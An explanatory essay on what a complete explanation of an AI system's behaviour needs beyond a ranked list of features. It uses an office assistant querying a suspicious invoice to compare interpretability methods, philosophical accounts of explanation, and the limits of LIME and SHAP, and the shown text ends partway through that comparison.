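# What a complete explanation of an AI system's behaviour requires beyond a list of features

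## What does it mean to explain what an AI system did?

An explanation of an AI system's behaviour describes, in terms a person can follow, how and why the system produced an output or took an action. The field that looks for such explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability. Many of its methods return a list of features, such as the words in a prompt that mattered most to the answer or the patterns inside the model that were most active at the time. Such a list can be accurate and still leave a person unsure why the system did what it did.

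Suppose a company uses a language model as an office assistant, and an employee tells it to pay a supplier's invoice. The account number on the invoice differs from the one on file. Instead of paying, the assistant asks the employee to confirm the new number. A list of the features behind this reply might be "invoice, bank account, fraud, caution". A fuller account would include the steps connecting them: the numbers differ, so the invoice may be a forgery, so paying is risky, so the assistant should ask first.

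The account and the list of features share some vocabulary but little else. The account starts from the input (the instruction, the invoice, the record on file), passes through intermediate results, which the model computes from the input and uses to produce its output, and ends with the request for confirmation. Its clauses relate to one another in a definite order, which the list lacks. The same list would also fit an assistant that paid the invoice and added a friendly warning about fraud, or one that queries every payment above a certain sum and never compares account numbers.

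The account is also false if the assistant only reacts to large sums, because "the numbers differ, so ask first" is a claim about what happened in the model. To test it, one could send the same request with matching numbers and see whether the assistant still asks. Researchers call this kind of deliberate change an intervention. Without such evidence, a chain of reasons is still a guess, though one that is easier to read than a list.

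### How a language model turns text into an output

Nobody wrote a rule about changed account numbers into the assistant. Developers train a language model on large amounts of text, and training sets the billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the model does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its developers do not understand how the models do most of the things they do. Developers do know the general design, called the transformer, and the arithmetic it performs.

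A model of this kind takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

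The model also acts by generating text. It writes a command in an agreed format, token by token, and ordinary software carries it out. At this level, paying the invoice and asking about it are two different continuations of the same text.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow a single token through one run of the model. The model first converts the token into a vector, a long list of numbers that carries general information about the token and its place in the text but nothing about the surrounding words. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which adds to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream.

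Every block has an attention layer and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head compares a "query" computed at the current position with "keys" computed at the positions up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's information the head copies into the current stream. This is how the token "bank", in a passage that has already mentioned water, mud and fish, comes to represent a riverbank. The MLP layer processes what attention has gathered at each position without drawing on other positions. For instance, it can combine "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one landmark, and it adds associated information stored in its parameters, such as the city where the bridge stands.

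After the last block, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Since each part writes to the stream by addition, the scores come out as a sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show. If x is the starting vector at the last position, A stands for what each attention head adds there, M for what each MLP layer adds, and W for the final conversion into scores, then

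scores = (x + sum of all A + sum of all M) × W

The formula makes it easy to rank the parts of a model by how much each contributed directly to the winning token, but this ranking leaves out indirect contributions. The model computes each later A and M from what earlier layers have written, so a head that adds almost nothing directly to the final score may have supplied information that a later layer depended on.

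The sums a model computes contain its intermediate results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, to finish a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin". They found internal activity corresponding to Texas, a word that appears in neither the input nor the answer. When they replaced that activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin, alongside the one through Texas. This case is one of their successes, and their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

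For the invoice, something comparable would have to happen at a position after both account numbers. Attention would have to bring information about the two numbers together, some layer would have to detect that they differ, and later layers would have to use that result to make a question more likely and a payment less likely. The model may also write out intermediate results before it acts, which researchers call a chain of thought, and that text becomes input for every later token. The written steps may not match the model's internal computation.

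### Two things called "feature"

Researchers sometimes use the word "feature" to mean a property of the input, such as a curve in a picture or the positive tone of a review, and sometimes to mean a component of the model. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation, which is what it stands for, and the second its vehicle, which is the internal pattern that stands for it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace a good deal of confusion to using one word for both.

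An input feature is a part or property of what the model receives, such as a word, a region of pixels or an applicant's income. Feature attribution methods score each input feature by its contribution to an output. A simple method described by Ferrando and colleagues deletes a token and measures how much the probability of the original output falls. If deleting the account number from the invoice makes the assistant's question much less likely, the account number gets a high score.

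An internal feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to occur with a recognisable concept or property. Its activation is its numerical value on a given input. Beckmann and Queloz recount that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet becomes active when a text in any of several languages names the Golden Gate Bridge or describes it without naming it, and when the model receives a photograph of it. Such patterns seldom coincide with single units of the network. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units and letting the concepts overlap, so a single unit may take part in dozens of unrelated concepts. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few internal features from a very large set. Researchers still dispute how reliably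 these features match the ones the model uses.

The list for the invoice mixes the two kinds. "Invoice" and "bank account" could be words in the input. "Fraud" is harder to place because it could be an internal feature that became active when the numbers differed, or a word in a scam notice that the supplier prints at the foot of every invoice. These are very different findings about the assistant, and the word alone is not enough to tell which is correct. Identifying internal features more carefully would settle that question, but Lindsey and colleagues, who work with millions of them, hold that understanding a model also requires knowing how its features interact.

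### What wants explaining, and for whom

Scientists usually describe a phenomenon carefully before they explain it, and Williams and colleagues urge researchers who study neural networks to do the same. "Why did the assistant behave like that?" is too vague to answer. The behaviour to be explained may be a single output, such as the assistant's question about one invoice, or a tendency, such as its habit of querying changed account details across hundreds of invoices. Ferrando and colleagues note that an explanation of a single prediction is usually called a local explanation. An explanation of the tendency need not explain the single output, or vice versa, since the assistant might usually react to changed account details but on this occasion have reacted to a misspelt company name.

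Asking what a network did with an input is also different from asking what it has learnt. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, compare the first to following a program as it runs and the second to inspecting the program's data structures. We could establish that the assistant's model contains a great deal of information about invoice fraud without knowing whether any of it affected what the assistant did on Tuesday morning.

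Actions that unfold over many steps raise further difficulties. Suppose the assistant searches the mailbox, opens the supplier's record, misreads a date, drafts a payment and then cancels it. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes such a run as a trajectory, a sequence of internal states, actions and observations that succeeds or fails as a whole. The paper compares two ways of explaining failures on two sets of test tasks for AI agents. Feature attribution could show which broad kinds of fault, such as poor recovery from errors, tended to go with failure over many runs, but it did not reliably identify what had gone wrong in a particular run. In the other approach, a language model read the log of each run, without access to the outcome, and marked which requirements the agent had violated. These marks located the fault in individual runs. Losing consistent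 track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower chance of success.

The contrast is partly due to the design, since a summary over many runs was unlikely to identify a step in one of them. The marks are also only as reliable as the language model that made them. The result is still useful to anyone who has to repair an agent. But locating the failure at the seventh step in a log does not show what inside the model produced that step, and Chaduvula and colleagues do not claim that it does.

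A good explanation also depends on its audience. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses "explainability" for explanations to ordinary people, especially users and people affected by a system's decisions, and "interpretability" for explanations to theorists, though many writers use the two words interchangeably. In the invoice case, the employee needs to know that the account number has changed and what to check, while the supplier wants to know why the money is late. A researcher would ask where in the model the comparison takes place and whether the same mechanism would respond to a changed postal address.

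More detail does not always serve the first audience better. ChatGPT's agent mode displays each step as it works, and Jang and Sundar (2026) argue in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that there are too many steps for users to review, which may make them less inclined to supervise the system. But short explanations can mislead. Gilpin and colleagues warn that researchers who judge explanations only by how much people like them will end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They also consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand. The employee's one-sentence explanation should therefore be an accurate summary of the researcher's long one.

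### Four senses of "complete"

How much an explanation must contain before it counts as complete is harder to say, partly because researchers use the word in several senses:

- For Gilpin and colleagues, completeness is accurate description of the system's operation, and an explanation has more of it the more situations it allows one to anticipate.
- In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), it means that the scores of the input features add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a neutral baseline, such as a black image.
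- For Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, it is a test of a circuit, a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation: no part of the circuit should be missing.
- In the broadest sense, a complete explanation is a full causal account, one that includes everything that produced the behaviour.

An explanation can be complete in one of these senses and badly incomplete in another. Scores for the words of the invoice may add up exactly but leave out a comparison between two numbers. One can always describe a neural network's whole operation accurately by printing every parameter and every calculation. Gilpin and colleagues call such a description perfectly complete. For ResNet, a popular image classifier, they give figures of about 50 million parameters and some ten billion arithmetical operations to classify one picture.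 No employee wondering about a payment could use such a printout, and a researcher would still have to work out an explanation from it.

A full causal account raises the opposite worry, that it has no natural stopping point. The mismatch between the numbers helped produce the assistant's question, but so did the model's training texts, the company's instructions, and the clerk who typed the old account number into the records four years ago. An explanation that had to include every cause would never end, so it needs a standard of relevance, which has to come from the question the explanation is meant to answer.

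## What do philosophers say an explanation must contain?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes one fact relevant to explaining another. Some require a deduction from laws. Others require an account of what would have happened under different conditions, a description of working parts, or a comparison with something that did not happen. Most of them had physics and biology in mind, but their accounts also apply to AI systems. These accounts differ on how much is needed to explain the assistant's question about the invoice.

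### Deduction from laws

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) ask why the mercury in a thermometer drops briefly and then quickly rises when someone plunges the thermometer into hot water. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands, leaving more room for the mercury, and the level falls. Once the heat reaches the mercury, the level rises because mercury expands considerably more than glass.

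This answer combines particular facts, such as that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury, with general laws about how the two materials expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the level will drop and then rise. If C stands for the particular conditions, L for the laws and E for the description of what happened, an explanation has the form

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

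Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of what is being explained must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must depend on at least one general law, the premises must be testable by experiment or observation, and they must be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, from "nomos", the Greek word for law.

A prediction has the same form as an explanation. The only difference is whether we already know that the event happened, so an explanation that could not have been used to predict the event is not fully adequate. By this standard, most everyday explanations are incomplete. For example, people say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone.

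In the invoice case, the law might be that the assistant asks before paying whenever the account number on an invoice differs from the one on file. The numbers differ, so it follows that the assistant asks. It is doubtful that this regularity deserves to be called a law, since it holds for one company's assistant and may end with the next software update. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss a similar difficulty in explaining a fall in American cotton prices in 1946. Newspapers attributed the fall to a large speculator who had begun to sell his stocks. That explanation relies on regularities in how people behave when their money is at risk. Hempel and Oppenheim call it incomplete because nobody can state these regularities precisely.

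The best-known objection to the account concerns a flagpole, an example that goes back to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. If the sun stands at an angle θ above the horizon, a pole of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, and

h = s × tan θ

We can deduce the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this explains why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but this does not explain why the pole is that high, even though both deductions meet all four requirements. Similarly, suppose the assistant asks for confirmation whenever the numbers differ, and only then. An auditor who finds the question in the log can deduce that the numbers differed, but the question does not explain why the supplier's account number had changed.

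Deductions can also contain premises that are irrelevant to the outcome. For example, all salt under a magician's spell dissolves in water, so one can deduce that a particular spoonful of enchanted salt will dissolve. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reply that adding claims about the spell to a sound explanation makes it worse, but it remains an explanation. This reply matters for neural networks because a deduction of the output is always available and nearly always contains much irrelevant material.

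### Deducing the output from the weights

Let W be a model's parameters, most of which researchers call weights, x the input, and f the fixed sequence of calculations that the model's design prescribes. Then

next-token probabilities = f(W, x)

Anyone who has W and x and can reproduce how the software picks tokens can deduce the assistant's reply word for word. The premises also have the right form, because the equation holds for every input, the invoice and the instruction supply the particular conditions, and one can test whether the company's computers run this function.

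Erasmus and colleagues accept that such a deduction is an explanation. Their example is a medical system, built on an 18-layer network, that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. They hold that one can explain why it put an image in a particular category by listing every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the system picks the most probable category. Hardly anyone could understand this list, but in their view its complexity doesn't stop it from being an explanation. They think people who call for explainable AI usually want explanations they can understand. They reserve the word "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

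In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that researchers still do not know why a neural network handles new inputs as it does, even though they know its weights exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can change any internal number at will. Biologists lack this degree of access and control. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. We know essentially everything there is to know formally about a neural network's implementation, but we cannot readily work out the algorithm from it.

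The printout of every parameter and calculation, which Gilpin and colleagues call perfectly complete, has the same shortcoming. It includes the arithmetic for the supplier's postal address and the date format, without marking which steps mattered. It also covers only this invoice. To find out whether the assistant would have asked if the numbers had matched, the employee needs a second printout, and the differences between the two will be scattered over billions of entries. A colleague who thinks the assistant compares account numbers and another who thinks it reacts to large sums can both accept every line of the printout, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

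In a sense the weights do contain the answer, because they determine what the model would do with any input. But one has to extract these facts one run at a time and know which runs to compare. Whether to call the printout an "explanation" is partly a question about words, and Erasmus and colleagues are entitled to their usage, but the employee's question remains open either way.

### What would have happened otherwise

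The philosopher James Woodward, most fully in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would have changed if its causes had been different. He takes causal relations to be those "potentially exploitable for the purposes of manipulation and control" (quoted in Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, 2016). In the standard example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. One can predict the storm from the needle, but holding the needle in place does not affect the weather. The flagpole example works the same way, since a longer pole would cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by sloping the ground would not lengthen the pole.

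Woodward sets strict conditions on an intervention to test whether X causes Y. It must set X independently of whatever normally determines X, must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and must not be correlated with any other cause of Y. Suppose that invoices with a changed account number usually have an unfamiliar layout as well. Replacing the suspicious invoice with an old, genuine one would change both the number and the layout. A proper intervention would change only the account number on the suspicious invoice, to the one on file.

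Interventions can separate hypotheses that a single case cannot. Suppose that the account numbers differ, the sum is large and the assistant asks for confirmation. At least four rules fit these facts, and each lets one deduce that the assistant asks:

| What makes the assistant ask | Invoice as sent | Number corrected | Sum made small | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different numbers | asks | pays | asks | pays |
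| A large sum | asks | asks | pays | pays |
| Either one | asks | asks | asks | pays |
| Only both together | asks | pays | pays | pays |

If either the wrong account number or the large sum is enough to trigger the question, correcting the number has no effect while the sum is still large. Someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the number was irrelevant. Woodward avoids this mistake by examining what one cause does when the other is absent, which here means comparing the last two columns.

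His account also removes the worry about laws. A generalisation can explain something without holding everywhere and always, if it holds under some range of interventions, and the wider the range, the better it explains. "The assistant asks when the numbers differ" can explain Tuesday's question even if an update on Friday makes the generalisation false.

Critics object that Woodward's account is circular because it defines causation in terms of interventions, which it defines in terms of causes. He grants that he has not reduced causation to anything more basic, but replies that one can intervene on X without already knowing whether X causes Y. Choosing the variables is a more practical difficulty. If the two account numbers differ only in their fourth digit, then "the fourth digit is a 7" is a poor explanation, yet it passes the test as well as "the numbers differ" does, because changing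 the 7 to match the record would stop the question. Even a well-chosen rule does not explain how a difference between two numbers leads to a question.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Biologists often explain a process by describing the mechanism behind it. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a final one. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules that cross a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its electrical state. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, crossing and binding are the activities. Organisation matters too, because the molecules would not arrive if the cells were too far apart.

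The three philosophers insist that an explanation must include activities. They point out that pneumonia disappears because of something penicillin does, not because of penicillin as such. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. A complete description has no gaps from start to finish. It need not go down to the level of atoms, though, because each field has a level that it treats as basic, and its descriptions of mechanisms normally end there.

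By this standard, the list "invoice, bank account, fraud, caution" names at most four entities and no activities connecting them. The route imagined earlier, in which attention brings the two account numbers together and a later layer detects that they differ, does include activities. It is a sketch of a mechanism, and it would become an explanation if someone found that the model works that way.

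Franklin-Hall objects that these requirements fail to exclude bad explanations. She describes four models of how a nerve cell that receives a chemical signal comes to release one of its own. Each model consists of organised parts that change in regular ways. The first is the textbook account, in which channels open and let charged particles into the cell. The second cites a slight vibration that the signal produces in the cell's membrane, which comes before the later stages but does not cause them. The third divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next. The fourth follows every atom. Only the textbook account is a good explanation, and Franklin-Hall argues that the mechanists have yet to say what rules out the other three. They require causes, natural parts and the right level of detail, but in her view they have not yet explained what it takes to meet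 these standards.

It is easy to make all three mistakes when explaining a neural network. An internal feature might become active whenever account numbers differ even though no later layer uses it, like the vibrating membrane. Someone could divide the network into four equal blocks of layers and truthfully report that each block changes the state of the next. The printout of every calculation has the same fault as the model that follows every atom.

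Interventions help identify the idle feature, since switching it off would change nothing. They help less with choosing parts and levels. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study the same animal as an organism, a set of organs or a collection of cells, and none of these levels is the true one. The best way to divide a network may also depend on whether a researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. This is a reasonable reply to the demand for one right level, but it means that a mechanistic explanation is complete only relative to a purpose.

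### Mechanisms in neural networks

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that the mechanistic account suits neural networks well. They complain that most work in explainable AI uses a separate method for each kind of user and question, and that the findings do not add up to an understanding of how a system works. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learnt to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label as the decisive part of the picture is accurate, but it does not explain why the label outweighed the fruit. Researchers examined the model's internals and found units that respond to both images and text. This made the mistake intelligible and gave grounds to expect similar mistakes with other objects.

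Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each unit in the early layers, Olah's group generated an artificial image that activated it as strongly as possible. They then sorted the units into families by what they seemed to detect, which for some was curves. The group traced the connections of these apparent curve detectors back to the input and found a circuit of about 50,000 parameters across five layers. Units that respond to simple edges feed units that respond to short lines, which feed units that respond to longer lines and rough curves. A final group of units combines the results into curves.

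The pictures alone might have misled the researchers, so they also tested the units on natural photographs. They used synthetic images to rule out that the units recognised a few particular curved objects, and found that a shape's colour and whether it was filled in made no difference. They then built a curve detector by hand, setting its weights according to their explanation, and it responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a mistaken explanation would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. Two networks can respond alike and work differently inside, but in this case tracing the connections also supported the explanation.

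The result is impressive but narrow. Kästner and Crook want explanations that cover the whole functional organisation of a trained network, and a curve circuit in the early layers falls far short of that. The circuit does not explain why InceptionV1 gives any particular photograph its label. Kästner and Crook also admit that this kind of research may take far more time and labour than applying a ready-made method.

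Rabiza (2026) makes a similar case in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI) and adds language models to the examples. He describes dividing a capacity into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the parts of the network that perform them (localisation), and putting the pieces back together (recomposition). He cautiously concludes that the search for mechanisms can uncover elements that traditional methods may overlook.

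### Why this and not that?

In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", a good answer is that nobody else was there. If it is on "apple", a good answer might be that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet. Bas van Fraassen made such cases central to the theory of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his view, a why-question has a topic, a contrast class of alternatives to that topic, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. The same sentence can therefore express several questions with different correct answers.

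Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) argues that to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. His example is paresis, a disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop. Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, which explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis. It does not explain why Jones developed it rather than Doe, who also had syphilis. In neither case can we deduce from laws that Jones would develop paresis, because few people with untreated syphilis do.

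In the invoice case, the assistant asked about the invoice instead of paying it because the account numbers differ. It asked the employee rather than the supplier, perhaps because the company instructs it to raise doubts with staff. It queried this invoice and not last week's because last week's showed the old number. All three answers can be true, but the employee probably wants only one. A researcher can also use the contrast, but not the printout, to decide which runs of the model to compare.

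Tim Miller brought this work to the attention of AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of findings from philosophy and psychology. He argues that people who ask why something happened usually have a particular alternative in mind, which he calls the foil, and often leave it unsaid. A system that can work out the foil has an easier task, because it can describe the difference and omit the other causes. If someone asks why a classifier labelled a picture a spider and not a beetle, the system can answer that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings.

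Räz agrees that contrasts are useful but denies that every explanation needs one. If a model is simple enough, stating the whole rule it follows can answer an open question about its output. A contrast can also leave out what should be scrutinised. Suppose a bank uses a model to refuse someone a loan, then tells her what income would have been enough. That answer treats the model as given, but she may object to the bank using it at all.

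Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a deeper objection to van Fraassen's version in 1987. They argued that he places no limits on what can count as relevant, so in a suitable context the positions of the planets could explain the date of a person's death. Räz takes a sensible middle course, in which the person asking chooses the question but facts about the model determine the answer. An employee who is suspicious of the supplier may find "the supplier has a record of fraud" a very satisfying explanation of why the assistant asked, but if nothing about that record ever reached the model, it is not part of the reason.

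### How much detail is enough?

Contrasts narrow an explanation down, but they don't settle how much of the remaining causal history it should include. In 1981 Peter Railton proposed the idea of an "ideal explanatory text", which would set out all the causes of an event, the laws that connect them and the workings of every mechanism involved. Nobody will ever write such a text, but in his view an actual explanation succeeds by conveying some of the information in it. David Lewis argued similarly in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that explaining an event means providing information about its causal history. That history is enormous, so any real explanation supplies only a small part of it.

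On Railton's and Lewis's accounts, "the numbers differ" can be a good explanation even though it leaves out nearly everything, and a full account is not necessarily what anyone should be given. Räz does not count the whole history of a model's output as an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to grasp. Erasmus and colleagues separate explanation from understanding, so they would have no reason to exclude it for its size. For Railton and Lewis, explanations draw on this history, and which part is worth passing on depends on the person asking.

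Michael Strevens, in *Depth* (2008), goes further and argues that leaving out detail can make an explanation better in itself, apart from any convenience to the reader. He starts with a true description of an event's causes that is full enough to entail the event. He then removes details, or makes them less specific, for as long as the description still entails the event. The details that remain are the ones that made a difference. To explain why a ball broke a window, for example, he would remove the gravitational pull of Mars on the ball and replace the ball's exact weight with "heavy enough". Strevens also requires the final description to cover causal processes of one kind, which rules out descriptions such as "either a ball hit the window or a singer shattered it".

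To explain the assistant's question, one could start with the printout and remove the details that made no difference. The postal address can be removed if the assistant would have asked the question whatever the address was. The exact digits can be removed if any two different numbers would have led to the same question, leaving only the fact that two numbers that should have agreed did not. But if the assistant compares only the first four digits, "the numbers differ" is too vague to entail the question, and the explanation has to say that those digits differ. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much can be left out.

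Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details improve an explanation. They were defending mechanists against critics who accused them of believing that more detail is always better. They define the complete mechanism for P rather than P′ as all and only the factors relevant to that difference. Other things being equal, an explanation that includes more of these factors is better than one that includes fewer.

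The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, since both discard whatever is irrelevant. They differ more in emphasis, as a case of redundancy shows. Suppose the assistant's model has two separate internal routes to the question, either of which would have been enough. Strevens's procedure can remove either route, so it yields two short explanations, each of which omits a route that was active. An engineer who plans to disable one route needs to know about both. Craver and Kaplan would say that she is asking about a different contrast, which has a longer complete answer. Their definition seems more useful for AI systems, because it allows the employee's sentence and the researcher's diagram each to be complete for its own question. Comparing rival explanations of the same thing requires further criteria.

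### Can people understand what networks learn?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on several of these accounts to define mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to explain neural networks by their internal mechanisms. An explanation belongs to it, they propose, if it meets four conditions:

- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the larger system that uses it.
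- It is ontic, in that it refers to things that really exist in the network. A convenient fiction that happens to predict well does not qualify.
- It is causal-mechanistic, and traces the process step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

These conditions exclude explanations that cite only a correlation, a purpose or a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that requiring explanations to be model-level also has a drawback, because people deal with whole systems. If the model writes a command to pay but the company's software blocks it because the account is unfamiliar, even a perfect explanation of the network would not show why the payment failed.

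Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define how well an explanation matches a model. Suppose an explanation implies internal values sᵢ at each layer i, and the model's actual values are xᵢ. They call the explanation faithful to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer, over a stated range of inputs. Matching only the outputs is a weaker test, since a different procedure might produce the same outputs. By the faithfulness definition alone, a printout of the model's internal values would score perfectly, so closeness is not enough. They say a good explanation also compresses what it describes into something people can understand and use to predict new cases. How much compression is acceptable depends on the purpose. Someone who must guarantee the safety of a critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly in one direction.

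All of this assumes that compressed, understandable explanations exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and its weak form holds that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have plenty of time, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true, but describe it as a conjecture without which the project could not succeed.

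A network may use many concepts that people do not have, though people could learn some of them with effort. A concept is called alien if it plays a causal part in the network's computation and nobody could translate it into human terms at all. A single alien concept that was important to a model's behaviour would refute the strong principle. To refute the weak principle, someone would have to show that most of the important behaviour depends on alien concepts.

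Neither would be easy to establish. Researchers' current inability to make sense of some part of a network is poor evidence that nobody ever will. Successes are weak evidence too if, like the curve detectors, they involve concepts people already had. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also leave others to define what "most" of a model's behaviour means and which class of intelligences the principle covers, so at present no experiment could strictly refute it. Researchers could still gather evidence by picking out internal components that interventions have shown to matter for many decisions, giving people the best available descriptions and training, and testing whether they can predict when each component will become active on new inputs. If people kept failing for most of the important components even as the descriptions and teaching improved, even the weak principle would be hard to defend.

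Erasmus and colleagues hold that a network full of alien concepts would still be explainable, because one could still deduce its outputs. That would be little help to the employee. Comparing two account numbers is an easy case, since everyone understands what it means for two numbers to differ. But the model may instead have learned a pattern from millions of business documents that usually accompanies a changed account number and that nobody has a word for. "The numbers differ" would then be only the closest human description, and it would be wrong for any invoice where the number changed without the pattern or the pattern appeared without a changed number.

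## What does a ranking of input features leave out?

Feature attribution methods largely do not address which concepts a model has learned. The most popular ones treat the model as a black box and compute scores by varying its input and recording how the output changes. Users tend to read these scores as a ranking. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, calculate their scores differently, but both represent the output as a sum of separate contributions.

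### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* They reasoned that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour near that input.

To explain how a classifier labelled a text, LIME makes thousands of copies of the text with words deleted at random and runs the classifier on each copy. It then looks for the weighted sum of words that best reproduces the classifier's outputs, counting copies close to the original more heavily than distant ones. If zᵢ is 1 when a copy retains word i and 0 when it lacks it, the simple model is

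g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₖzₖ

The weights w₁ to wₖ are the scores. A cap on the number of words, often ten, keeps the result short enough to read. With images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that they already knew which features each prediction used, at most ten. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They also acknowledged that LIME cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", for instance, the presence or absence of particular patches cannot explain the label. If a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum of features that matches it.

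### How SHAP works

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP, a method based on game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's joint earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the input features, and the earnings are the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline.

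The calculation starts with no features present and adds them one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each step. The change that a feature makes may depend on which others are already there, so one repeats this for every possible order and averages the results. Let F be the set of all features, S a set of features that does not include feature i, and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

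φᵢ = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Most models cannot run on an incomplete input, so an absent feature needs a substitute value. Users can take one from a fixed baseline or average over many values from the training data. Twenty features have over a million subsets, so software usually estimates the scores from a sample of subsets.

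Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values have all three of the following desirable properties. The scores and the baseline output add up to the actual output, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls completeness. A feature missing from the input scores zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall. This is a good argument for preferring SHAP to other sums, but it does not show that an explanation should be a sum.

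### The same scores for "and" and "or"

Suppose that a model has two inputs, A and B, each of which can be 0 or 1. Both are 1 on this occasion, and the baseline for both is 0. In the invoice case, A could stand for "the account numbers differ" and B for "the sum is large", with an output of 1 if the assistant asks for confirmation and 0 if it pays. Compare an assistant that asks only when both conditions hold with one that asks when either does:

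| Inputs set to 1 | Output under "A and B" | Output under "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half. A comes first in one order and second in the other:

- Under "and", A's score is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5.
- Under "or", A's score is ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5.

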